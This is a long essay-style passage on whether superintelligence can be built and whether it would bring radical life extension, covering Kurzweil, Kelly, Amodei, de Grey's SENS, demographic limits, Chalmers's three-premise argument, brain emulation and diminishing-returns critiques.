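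The New York Review of Books objects that "the file is not the person", because the file leaves out anything that cannot be programmed. This assumes that something important about a person cannot be programmed, which Kurzweil denies. A scan that does no damage is a harder case for him. The original person would get up from the scanner, still ageing, and the copy would wake up somewhere else. If the original then died, the copy's survival would be little comfort, and it is hard to see why a scan that destroyed the brain should be any better. Defenders of the pattern view can answer that the original and the copy are both continuations of the earlier person, and that ordinary ideas of identity were never meant for such cases. No measurement would settle the disagreement, since both sides expect the same behaviour from the copy.

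Kurzweil stretches the idea further with his plan for his father, who died in 1970. He has kept fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and bills, and expects a future AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew his father. He says the result could be "more like my father than my father would be, were he to live". Even a convincing likeness built from other people's memories would hardly count as his father's survival, though it might comfort a son.

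Uploading a mind would not guarantee immortality. Kurzweil concedes that software often fails to last, and an uploaded mind would need working computers and a society willing to run them.

### Could a superintelligence think its way to a cure?

Leaving uploading aside, either claim can be true without the other. In *Thinkism* (2008), Kelly argues that smarter-than-human intelligence could arrive without life extension. He sees nothing in the universe that would prevent a machine as smart as people, and probably nothing that would prevent a smarter one, which he thinks might appear well before 2045. He then imagines that it arrives on Kurzweil's 97th birthday and says "not much" would happen the next day.

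Kelly was replying to a scenario, popular among enthusiasts, in which a new superintelligence takes over the internet's spare computing power and works out in a few hours how proteins fold. It orders some custom proteins by email, and within days has a device that can build advanced nanotechnology. The scenario assumes that intelligence alone can solve problems, a belief Kelly calls "thinkism". He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about every existing paper, because the papers don't contain the necessary facts. Finding those facts requires experiments, which take days, months or years on living things, and a faster mind doesn't make a cell divide any sooner. A superintelligence could simulate cells very quickly, but it would still have to check the simulations against real cells.

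Since Kelly wrote, AI has done very well at the protein step. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins, and the work won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and self-assembling nanotechnology did not follow within days. Both facts fit Kelly's account fairly well, though AlphaFold is a specialised program and not a superintelligence.

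Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the fullest reply in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which shares its title with the book chapter on Kurzweil. He agrees that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and that experiments impose delays nobody can remove. He borrows an idea from economics to argue that whether a research field gains from more intelligence depends on what it is short of, just as an air force short of planes gains nothing from more pilots. He thinks biology is short of intelligence to a surprising degree.

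Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, and researchers often could have made them earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many AI systems working as biologists, designing experiments and directing robots or people to carry them out, might make such discoveries ten times as fast. Many of the discoveries are independent, so laboratories could pursue them at the same time. Amodei concludes that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because of the delays Kelly describes.

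He also thinks clinical trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. Ageing is a hard case for this argument because a vaccine trial can count infections within months, while a treatment meant to add thirty years to people's lives takes decades to test directly. Amodei accepts that drugs against ageing need a quicker test. The obvious candidate is a biomarker, a measurement of the body that reliably predicts later health and survival. To know that a biomarker is reliable, researchers must eventually compare it with how long treated people live.

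Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* reports that Amodei nevertheless expects human lifespan to double to about 150 years, after which people might reach escape velocity. He mentions drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by as much as half, and turtles that live for 200 years. The turtles are evidence that flesh and blood can last that long, but not that anybody can make a human body as durable.

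Some readers thought Amodei too cautious. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei machines of loving grace* pointed out that he assumes AI will stay only somewhat above the best humans for five to ten years, without arguing that progress would stop there. In a footnote, Amodei says AI will probably help to build better AI, but with less effect than people imagine, because the returns to intelligence diminish. A far more able system might well need fewer experiments, but it would still need some, and neither Kelly nor Amodei can say how many rounds of slow experiments a cure for ageing still requires.

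### Repairing the body without superintelligence

Life extension might also be separate from the singularity because biologists might achieve it without help from a superintelligence. The best-known proposal is Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS, by Aubrey de Grey, a British specialist in the biology of ageing. He saw ageing as the build-up of damage that the body does to itself as it stays alive. He sorted the damage into seven categories, including the loss of cells and the accumulation of worn-out ones, and proposed a therapy for each. Since the therapies would repair damage after it appeared, their makers would not have to understand fully how it arose. People would return periodically for better repairs.

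de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, thought that effective therapies for people were at least 25 years away and possibly 100. He was more definite about mice. Take a long-lived strain, begin treatment when the animals have lived two-thirds of their normal span, and treble the time they have left. A mouse that would normally die at three would live to five. Given about $100 million a year, he saw a high probability of reaching this within ten years.

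De Grey's colleagues were unpersuaded, and the argument became public in 2005. In *Resistance to debate on how to postpone ageing is delaying progress*, published in *EMBO Reports*, de Grey (2005) accused biogerontologists of causing deaths by avoiding open discussion. That November, 28 researchers, including several leading figures in the field, rejected his programme in the same journal in *Science fact and the SENS agenda* (Warner, Anderson and colleagues, 2005). The same issue carried a letter from de Grey, *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology*.

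In July 2005, the magazine Technology Review invited biologists to show that SENS was so wrong that it was "unworthy of learned debate". A year later, its judges decided that nobody had shown this, and regarded SENS as science or engineering at an early stage. One group of challengers rejected the verdict in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* (Estep, 2006), arguing that generally accepted evidence contradicted key claims of SENS and that de Grey had misunderstood and misrepresented the relevant science.

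Twenty years later the main criticism is about evidence. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (García-Barranquero and Pérez-González, 2025) cites the objection that whoever proposes a new theory must support it, and that nobody has shown SENS to work in complex organisms. The paper also finds that SENS supporters tend to blame disappointing results on a lack of money. That makes a forecast like de Grey's about mice hard to score, because he attached a budget to it. The chief rival to SENS, the "hallmarks of aging" framework, has become the standard one among researchers. It also treats ageing as something medicine can alter, but its usual goal is more years of good health rather than a radically longer life.

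Animal experiments give some hope that human lives can be extended. Silencing a single gene can nearly double the life of a worm, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025), an essay in favour of longevity research. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, writes that restricted diets and the drug rapamycin postpone the diseases of old age in animals and so lengthen their maximum lifespan. He thinks that Calment's record has stood because doctors have not yet used such treatments on people. But the effects may be smaller in humans. De Grey himself argued that long-lived species gain proportionally much less from the mechanisms that restricted diets set off, and may gain only about as many extra months as a mouse does, which was one of his reasons for preferring repair.

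The cardiologist Eric Topol said in an April 2026 interview, *Eric Topol, MD, Discusses Longevity, AI, and Evidence-Based Medicine*, that biotechnology companies had slowed and even reversed ageing in mice and rats, but "not in humans". He thought the science was very good, and contrasted it with the clinics and supplement sellers who charge for treatments that lack supporting data.

### How far medicine is from escape velocity

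Death records give a rough idea of how much faster progress would have to be. S. Jay Olshansky, a demographer who had signed the 2005 reply to de Grey, led the 2024 study *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the 21st Century*. It covered the eight countries where people live longest, along with Hong Kong and the United States. In the longest-lived populations, life expectancy at birth had risen by an average of only six and a half years since 1990, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. The data ran to 2019, and the maximum lifespan did not change over that period, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024).

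A gain of 6.5 years over the 29 years from 1990 to 2019 is about 0.22 years, or less than three months, per calendar year. Escape velocity requires a gain of a full year per calendar year, so progress would have to be about four and a half times as fast and stay at that pace.

Even the best stretch of the twentieth century fell well short. The La Follette School of Public Affairs' *New research reveals longevity gains slowing, life expectancy of 100 unlikely* describes a study of 23 rich countries that followed people by year of birth. Life expectancy rose by about five and a half months (0.46 years) with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born from 1939 to 2000, the forecast gain is two and a half to three and a half months per birth year.

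These figures are for life expectancy at birth, whereas escape velocity concerns the years that living people have left. Much of the rapid gain before 1939 came from saving infants and young children, which raises the average a great deal but does nothing for a person of seventy. Rich countries cannot repeat that gain, because so few children there now die.

De Grey's own definition avoids this problem by using death rates. In the age range where most people die, the risk of dying within the year is about 10 per cent higher for each extra year of age. If medicine lowers the risk at every age by 2 per cent a year, a person's risk still rises by nearly 8 per cent with each birthday (1.10 × 0.98 = 1.078). If medicine lowers it by 10 per cent a year, the person's risk falls by 1 per cent instead (1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99). De Grey calculated that if medicine began lowering the risk this fast at every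 age and never stopped, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

Longevity escape velocity requires that the decline never stop, a condition that is easy to overlook. People who had reached it would depend on new discoveries every year, unlike a rocket, which can switch off its engines once it reaches escape velocity and will not fall back. A few years of progress would not guarantee that it continued.

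Olshansky takes the slowdown as a sign that medicine can gain little more by treating one disease at a time, because older people who survive a heart attack are still vulnerable to other diseases as they age. But he calls the barrier "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall", and thinks treatments that slow ageing itself could break through it. His conclusion that radical life extension is implausible this century therefore applies to a future without such treatments.

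Advocates of life extension make the same point with more optimism. *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* (Fight Aging!, 2024) replies that past trends come from a medicine that never tried to treat ageing and that companies are now trying, though it admits that none of this has reached patients on any scale. Researchers also disagree about whether human lifespan has a natural limit. *There may not be a limit on how long humans can live* (Prater, 2023) describes a study by David McCarthy and Po-Lin Wang, who concluded that if a limit exists, "we are not yet approaching it". That would leave room for longer lives but would not supply the missing factor of four and a half.

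The trend shows that ordinary medical progress will not bring escape velocity by 2029, but it doesn't rule out a new development that would. It also has no bearing on superintelligence, because a machine could be far better than people at mathematics, engineering and politics even if everybody still died by 122.

### When a decision depends on both claims

Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* joined the two predictions again. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will eventually die. He assumes that a superintelligence that went well would greatly lengthen the lives of existing people, and he finds that, considering only their interests, even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

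The argument depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose that a person has 40 years left without superintelligence and would have 1,000 with it, provided that it does not kill everyone first. Building it then raises that person's expected years of life if the risk of death is below 96 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, because experiments on ageing stay slow, the risk must be below 33 per cent. Someone could agree with Bostrom that superintelligence is coming and disagree about when to build it, purely because of a different view of biology.

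Opponents of haste also object that researchers could go on working on ageing with biotechnology and existing AI, so the choice is not between superintelligence and death. Supporters of speed answer that decades of such work have produced little, and that nobody has lived to 120 in this century. The two sides disagree about how quickly biology can advance without superintelligence, and how much superintelligence would speed it up.

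| | Superintelligence | Radical life extension |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | A system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually all cognitive domains | People living far past 122 years, with ageing slowed or reversed |
| How long a test takes | Minutes to months for most tasks; years for the largest research projects | A few years in mice; decades in people, unless a biomarker proves reliable |
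| Main obstacle | Disputed: critics name missing abilities, limited resources and mathematical limits | Incomplete knowledge of ageing, and slow experiments on living bodies |
| Evidence by December 2026 | Machines surpass the best people in some domains, but not in virtually all | Longer lives in worms and rodents; no treatment has taken anyone past the 1997 record |

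## The case that superintelligence can be built, 2008 to 2014

The failure of the arguments against superintelligence is only a weak reason to think that people could build it. Between 2008 and 2014, several philosophers tried to give stronger reasons. They argued from what a brain is, from how brains arose, and from the physical differences between brains and computers. Chalmers set out his version as a series of premises, so anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong.

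### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers argued as follows:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, then soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, then soon afterwards there will be superintelligence.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon afterwards" to mean within decades. All three premises assume that no defeater intervenes. His defeaters include shortages of energy and money as well as wars and bans, so a critic who thinks superintelligence would cost too much could accept every premise.

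The argument does not depend on a particular date. Forecasts have changed considerably since Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that prediction markets and models based on computing power now give central estimates in the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers gave a median estimate of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task.

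Each premise after the first assumes the one before it, so a reader can estimate the chance of the conclusion by multiplying the chances of the premises. Suppose, for illustration, that without defeaters the first premise has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the second 90 per cent and the third 80 per cent. The chance of the conclusion is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65 per cent. To get this below 10 per cent, a critic must lower either the first premise alone to less than 14 per cent or all three to about 46 per cent each. Being slightly less sure of every premise isn't enough, since three premises at 70 per cent each still give 34 per cent.

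The probability of the first premise is hard to lower that far because the premise could come true in several ways. If brain emulation has a 75 per cent chance of working, and other methods have a 60 per cent chance if it fails, then the chance that something works is 1 − (0.25 × 0.4), which is the 90 per cent assumed above. A critic who proved that emulation could not work would lower the first premise only to 60 per cent, and the conclusion to 43 per cent. To lower them further, the critic would need an objection that applies to every route.

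### Emulating a brain

Chalmers's main argument for the first premise starts from the claim that the brain is a machine, meaning that its parts interact according to physical laws. He argues that people will one day be able to emulate this machine closely enough to produce roughly the same behaviour. Such an emulation would count as human-level AI, since he measures intelligence by behaviour. The argument relies on the idea that a computer can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy, a version of the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle.

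Someone could reply that a non-physical mind steers the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that it affects the brain in ways nobody could imitate. He adds that people know too little about the brain to settle the matter entirely.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out what an emulation would require, drawing on a workshop of specialists in Oxford the year before. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into pieces and image all of it. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that the images would have to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres can be only 50 nanometres across. Software would correct distortions, trace each neuron from one piece to the next, find the synapses where neurons pass signals to each other, and estimate how each one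 behaves. A computer would then run a mathematical model of all these parts, with a simulated body and perhaps a simulated environment.

Brain emulation is attractive because nobody would have to understand intelligence to build it. The builders would need to know what the brain's parts are, how they connect and how each responds to its neighbours, and thinking would emerge when the model ran. Because brains are noisy, an emulation would succeed if it stayed within the range of things the original person might have done, without matching that person's behaviour exactly. For Chalmers's premise, a model with the learning ability of a typical human would be enough, even if it did not reproduce a particular person.

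The biggest unknown in 2008 was how much detail a brain model needs. An engineer can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits and ignoring the electric currents underneath, because the small-scale physics makes no difference to the logic. Turbulent water is different, since small eddies affect large ones and a model that leaves them out goes wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that brains are more like the computer, with a level somewhere between atoms and whole brain regions below which details stop mattering. They accepted that if no such level exists, whole brain emulation is infeasible. They listed eleven candidate levels. Most of the workshop participants expected the required level to lie between networks of firing neurons and the chemistry inside cells, though two thought that a first emulation might have to include the structure and arrangement of protein complexes.

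Eighteen years later, nobody has emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, describes models of a worm that reproduce some of its behaviours, and models of the whole fruit-fly brain that reproduce known activity in its circuits. Most wiring maps still lack information about the molecules at each connection, so it is hard to tell what the connections do. The survey's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, identifies a shortage of experimental data as the main obstacle, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Scientists have not yet recorded the activity of every brain cell in any organism, even the worm, which has about 300 neurons.

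Mapping a brain is still expensive. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who led the survey, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain of 70 million neurons would cost $200–300 million, and that having people correct the computer's tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. Automation is quickly reducing the cost of correction, and the survey projects a cost of about one dollar per neuron by 2030, down from about $16,000 in 1986. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost about $86 billion, and the map would show only the wiring.

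The authors think emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, could arrive within a decade. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. The capacity to record from neurons has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, and at that rate a further millionfold increase would take about fifty years. At the slower average rate since the 1980s, roughly fivefold per decade, it would take nearly ninety. These estimates are crude, partly because physical limits may prevent anyone from recording a whole human brain at once. But they suggest that emulation has a reasonable chance of succeeding on Chalmers's timescale of centuries and very little chance of producing the first human-level AI soon.

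### Repeating what evolution did

Chalmers also supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human-level intelligence without planning or understanding anything, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to do it too, and much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made the same argument in the 1970s with an analogy to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

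In one version of the argument, engineers would rerun evolution on computers by breeding programs and keeping the cleverest. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated the computing power this would take. They assumed that all the insects alive at any time have 10²⁴ neurons between them, and raised the figure to 10²⁵ to cover other animals. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶, and another century of Moore's law would not have closed the gap. Engineers could skip much of what evolution did, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

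The other version, which requires no such simulation, takes the success of blind evolution as a sign that intelligence is not terribly hard to find, and concludes that engineers will find it by some method of their own. Shulman and Bostrom saw a difficulty here as well, called an observation selection effect. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who looks into the history of their own planet will find that it evolved there, because planets where it didn't evolve have nobody to look. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth therefore seems to give no clue about how hard it was to evolve.

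How much damage the effect does depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. Everyone in the heads world would see a number that low, but only one in a hundred people in the tails world would, so heads is a hundred times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence that many people exist. That makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you see your room number, and seeing it brings the odds back to even.

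If the self-indication assumption is right, the evolutionary argument holds up well. A universe where intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more observers, so our existence alone is overwhelming evidence that we live in one. Shulman and Bostrom admit that many people will find this too strong a conclusion to draw from so little evidence.

Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the argument can be only partly saved, using details of Earth's history. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not that they will find it in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became clever separately. Getting from a simple nervous system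 to a fairly clever animal therefore can't be extremely unlikely, at least on a planet like Earth. The nervous system itself may still have been the unlikely step, because all these animals inherited it from a shared ancestor. It is also possible that an octopus's kind of intelligence could never develop into a human's.

The timing of intelligence's appearance on Earth gives another clue to how many unlikely steps evolution needed. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the reasoning with someone who has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, some of which would normally take far longer than an hour. Nearly all attempts fail, but in the rare successes the hard locks all take about the same time, however hard they are, and about that much time is left over. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so intelligence appeared about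 80 per cent of the way through. If evolution had to get through *n* very unlikely steps, the chance of finishing that early, among planets that finish at all, is roughly 0.8ⁿ. For seven steps this is 21 per cent, and for fifty about one in 70,000.

So there were probably only a few such steps. The same reasoning suggests that at most one came in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor, but even one could be prohibitively hard. The physicist Brandon Carter, who devised this kind of reasoning, thought the timing of human evolution made it likely that intelligence is very rare.

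In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers accepted that these worries make the evolutionary argument secondary to the one from emulation. The selection effect does not undermine the narrower claim that human-level intelligence is physically possible, because the existence of even one human brain proves it, however much luck was needed to produce that brain.

### Room above the human level

Brain emulation strongly supports the first premise but only weakly supports the second, because beyond a certain point a more faithful emulation is not a more intelligent one. Chalmers argues that the second premise needs an "extendible method", one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since nobody knows how to do it better and get geniuses. Machine learning probably is extendible, because researchers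 can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. If emulation came first, emulated scientists running at high speed might find an extendible method.

A critic can resist the second premise by suggesting that people are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that people can create intelligence up to the human level but no further. Chalmers considers both unlikely. Evolution produced human intelligence only recently, and it would be surprising if it had already come close to the upper limit.

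Bostrom's 2014 book gave physical reasons for thinking that the limit is much higher. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while processors complete billions of cycles. Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than about 120 metres per second, and light travels more than two million times as fast. Signal speed also limits size. If any two parts of a system must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within a hundredth of a second, a brain made of nerve fibres can be about 60 centimetres across, and a machine with optical links can be about 1,500 kilometres across. The birth canal also limits the size of a human brain, and food limits its energy supply.

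*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein and colleagues, 2026) lists six advantages of digital systems over brains, all of which grow as computers improve. Some concern what happens after a system has learned something. A program can pass on everything it has learned to a new copy in the time it takes to copy a file, whereas a surgeon's skill is lost when the surgeon dies. The table shows the main differences between brains and machines.

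| | Human brain | Digital system |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres per second | Up to nearly 300 million metres per second |
| Size | Limited by the skull and the body's energy supply | Can fill a building, and can grow after it starts running |
| Speed of thought | Roughly fixed | Rises with faster or more numerous processors |
| Memory | Holds a handful of items in mind at once | Can take in several books within seconds |
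| Copying | Nobody can copy a trained adult | Exact copies, including what the system has learned |
| Sharing what is learned | Speech, writing and practice | Copies can pool their experience and their learning signals directly |
| Moving to better hardware | Impossible | Possible, sometimes while the system is running |

These comparisons are easy to overrate. A processor that switches ten million times as fast as a neuron doesn't think ten million times as fast, because a neuron does more each time it fires than a transistor does in one cycle, and an enormous number of neurons work at the same time. Genewein and colleagues mention that analogue hardware, which the brain resembles, could in principle use less energy than digital hardware. They also describe the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep abstractions because they can take in and give out so little information,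 and that machines without this constraint may never learn to. Genewein and colleagues doubt that AI will stop near the human level, at least when many systems work together, but accept that diminishing returns or limits on computing power could determine how far it gets.

Fast hardware is also useless without the right program. In 2010 Chalmers thought that software was the biggest bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The table therefore gives little support to the first premise. It gives much more to the second, which assumes that a human-level program already exists. Such a program could run faster and in thousands of copies that learn from one another, and it is hard to see what would limit the whole system to the level of one person.

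### What the critics answered

The psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed the singularity in IEEE Spectrum's 2008 issue on the subject. He wrote that being able to picture a future is not evidence that it is likely or even possible, and gave the examples of domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars, which people had promised in his childhood. He added that processing power alone does not magically solve problems.

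Pinker is right that a vivid scenario proves nothing, and his remark about processing power agrees with what Chalmers says about software. But the jet pack example shows that something possible can fail to catch on. Inventors have built working jet packs, and people don't commute with them because they are dangerous, noisy and expensive. The arguments from emulation and evolution also start from the existing human brain, not from an imagined future. Anyone who rejects them has to explain why nobody could match or improve on the brain.

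The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to Chalmers in 2012. By Chalmers's count, four thought a singularity likely, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were thoroughly sceptical. Only three of the thorough sceptics discussed his premises in detail. The tally is weak evidence of expert opinion because the editors invited people with very different backgrounds, including a physicist who argued that the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable.

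Several of the sceptics doubted that anyone could capture what matters in a brain. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield stressed that neurons constantly adapt, unlike fixed components, and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky thought that brains, or the history that produced them, might be too complex to reproduce. Chalmers replied that an emulation could include the adaptation, though it would need more detail, and that it only has to match a brain to within the brain's own background noise. He guessed that people would be able to simulate individual cells and their changing connections well by 2100, and allowed a second century for the remaining structure and a third century for the body and its surroundings. The slow progress since then is evidence against predictions of an emulated human by the 2030s, but hardly against Chalmers's guess of three hundred years.

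The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord offered something closer to a proof of impossibility. Computer scientists can rank machines by the problems they could solve with unlimited time and memory. All ordinary computers belong to the same class as the Turing machine, and theorists have described imaginary machines in a higher class. Bringsjord argued that a machine in the lower class can never create one in the higher class, so a series of AI systems designing their successors could never reach superintelligence. He also held that people already belong to the higher class, in which case AI would never even reach human level.

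Chalmers made four replies. First, if people belong to the lower class, then so do mice, apes and Einstein, so the class spans a huge range of intelligence, and there is no sign that Einstein is at the top. Second, the theorem covers only what a machine can do by calculating, and a machine with access to the physical world might build a higher-class machine from materials whose behavior it couldn't compute. Third, there is little reason to think that people belong to the higher class, since the arguments for it are versions of the Gödel argument. Fourth, if people do belong to it, nature must contain higher-class processes, and engineers might use them too. The first reply is enough to defeat the main argument, because nothing in the definition of superintelligence requires solving problems that no ordinary computer could solve.

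The third premise is probably the most open to attack. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in a system's intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the improvements might shrink at each step. If the first gain is 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain never goes much above 21 per cent, however many steps there are. Chalmers answered that his argument defines each step as at least a fixed amount, so the gains cannot shrink in this way. That makes the argument valid, but McDermott can still doubt that steps of that size will keep coming, and testing that doubt requires models of growth and evidence about research.

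Chalmers expected them because small differences between designers seem to make large differences to what they design. Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person of his time would have invented nothing important. Chalmers also argued that speed and numbers could make up for many limits in a system's thinking. A system that did in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of scientists did in years would be far beyond people, even if it had no thought that a person couldn't have.

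Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 responses concentrated on the proportionality thesis. One of the objections he found most interesting came from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley, who said that Good's reasoning seems to apply equally well to teaching. A teacher better than any now alive could train even better teachers, who would train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion" that nobody expects. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the capacity of the human brain would eventually limit the gains. Designers of AI may avoid the second problem because they can change the learner as well as the lessons, but it is much less clear whether they can avoid the first.

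## Diminishing returns and the limits of self-improvement, 2011 to 2026

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on how the difficulty of research changes as machines get better at it. In most fields the easy discoveries come first, and later ones take more people, money or time. If designing intelligent machines is like this, each generation will be better at a task that has also become harder, and it isn't obvious whether ability or difficulty will grow faster.

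### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves relied on this pattern in 2011 when they argued that no singularity would arrive by 2045. They held that the deeper scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the "complexity brake". Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their contrast between a computer, which has billions of identical transistors, and a brain, in which evolution has shaped every structure for a particular job. They added that important discoveries don't arrive on schedule. *Existential risk from AI*, a set of notes on such arguments, quotes their remark that "unpredictable flashes of insight" interrupt long stretches of slow laboratory work.

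In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in *The Singularity Is Near*. He answered Allen's "complexity brake" by arguing that scientists can understand a system without describing every part of it. To model a pancreas, for example, they need to understand one islet cell well and then work out what a large number of them do together. He also repeated his argument that the brain's design has to fit into the genome.

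Neuroscience has stayed slow since then, as the state of brain emulation shows. But Allen and Greaves also expected the brake to slow AI research, and they were much less accurate about that. AI developers made most of their progress by training networks on more data with more computing power, and they never acquired the deep theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought they would need. AI Impacts identifies a gap in the argument that helps to explain this. Even if a field is slow and has far to go, no one can predict from that whether it will reach a particular point by a particular date without some measure of progress.

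### Curves that flatten

The physicist Theodore Modis, whom Thorstad cites, argued in 2012 that rapid growth is usually the early part of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off as it approaches a limit. Thorstad gives the example of the human population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to past population figures, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. Near the end of 2026, the population is a little more than 8 billion. Thorstad uses a United Nations projection in which it levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

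The S-curve objection is a good warning against extending a trend, but an S-curve can level off at any height. Its early part also looks so much like an exponential that nobody can tell from the data alone where it will bend. Anyone who uses the objection to argue against superintelligence therefore has to explain what will stop the growth, and at what level.

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later turned to brain research, argued in IEEE Spectrum's 2008 issue on the singularity that a computer able to design faster computers might speed up progress for a while. But because there are limits to how big and fast computers can be, engineers would end up where they would have anyway, only a bit sooner. This is a sound reason to reject an infinite rise, but a much weaker argument against superintelligence, because the physical comparison between brains and machines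 suggests that the limits of computing lie far above the brain.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad's 2024 paper has the fullest set of objections. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that a claim this extraordinary needs very strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect slower growth.

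He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the fish in shallow water first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because chip-makers kept adding people and money while the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold. This undermines part of Bostrom's case because, as Riley Harris explains in a summary of the paper, Bostrom had treated the regular doubling of computer capacity as the product of roughly constant effort.

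Bottlenecks could slow machines down too. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Thorstad expects some steps to be hard to speed up, such as mining materials, building factories and generating power. Chip-makers are also reaching physical limits. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips with more of them need more energy and risk overheating.

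Thorstad's remaining reason is that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey that found exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

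The strength of the case for diminishing returns depends on the scale used to measure progress, a problem that the philosopher Toby Ord discusses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Chess players' Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points per decade improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. It is unclear which is the natural measure of skill at chess, and even less clear for intelligence in general.

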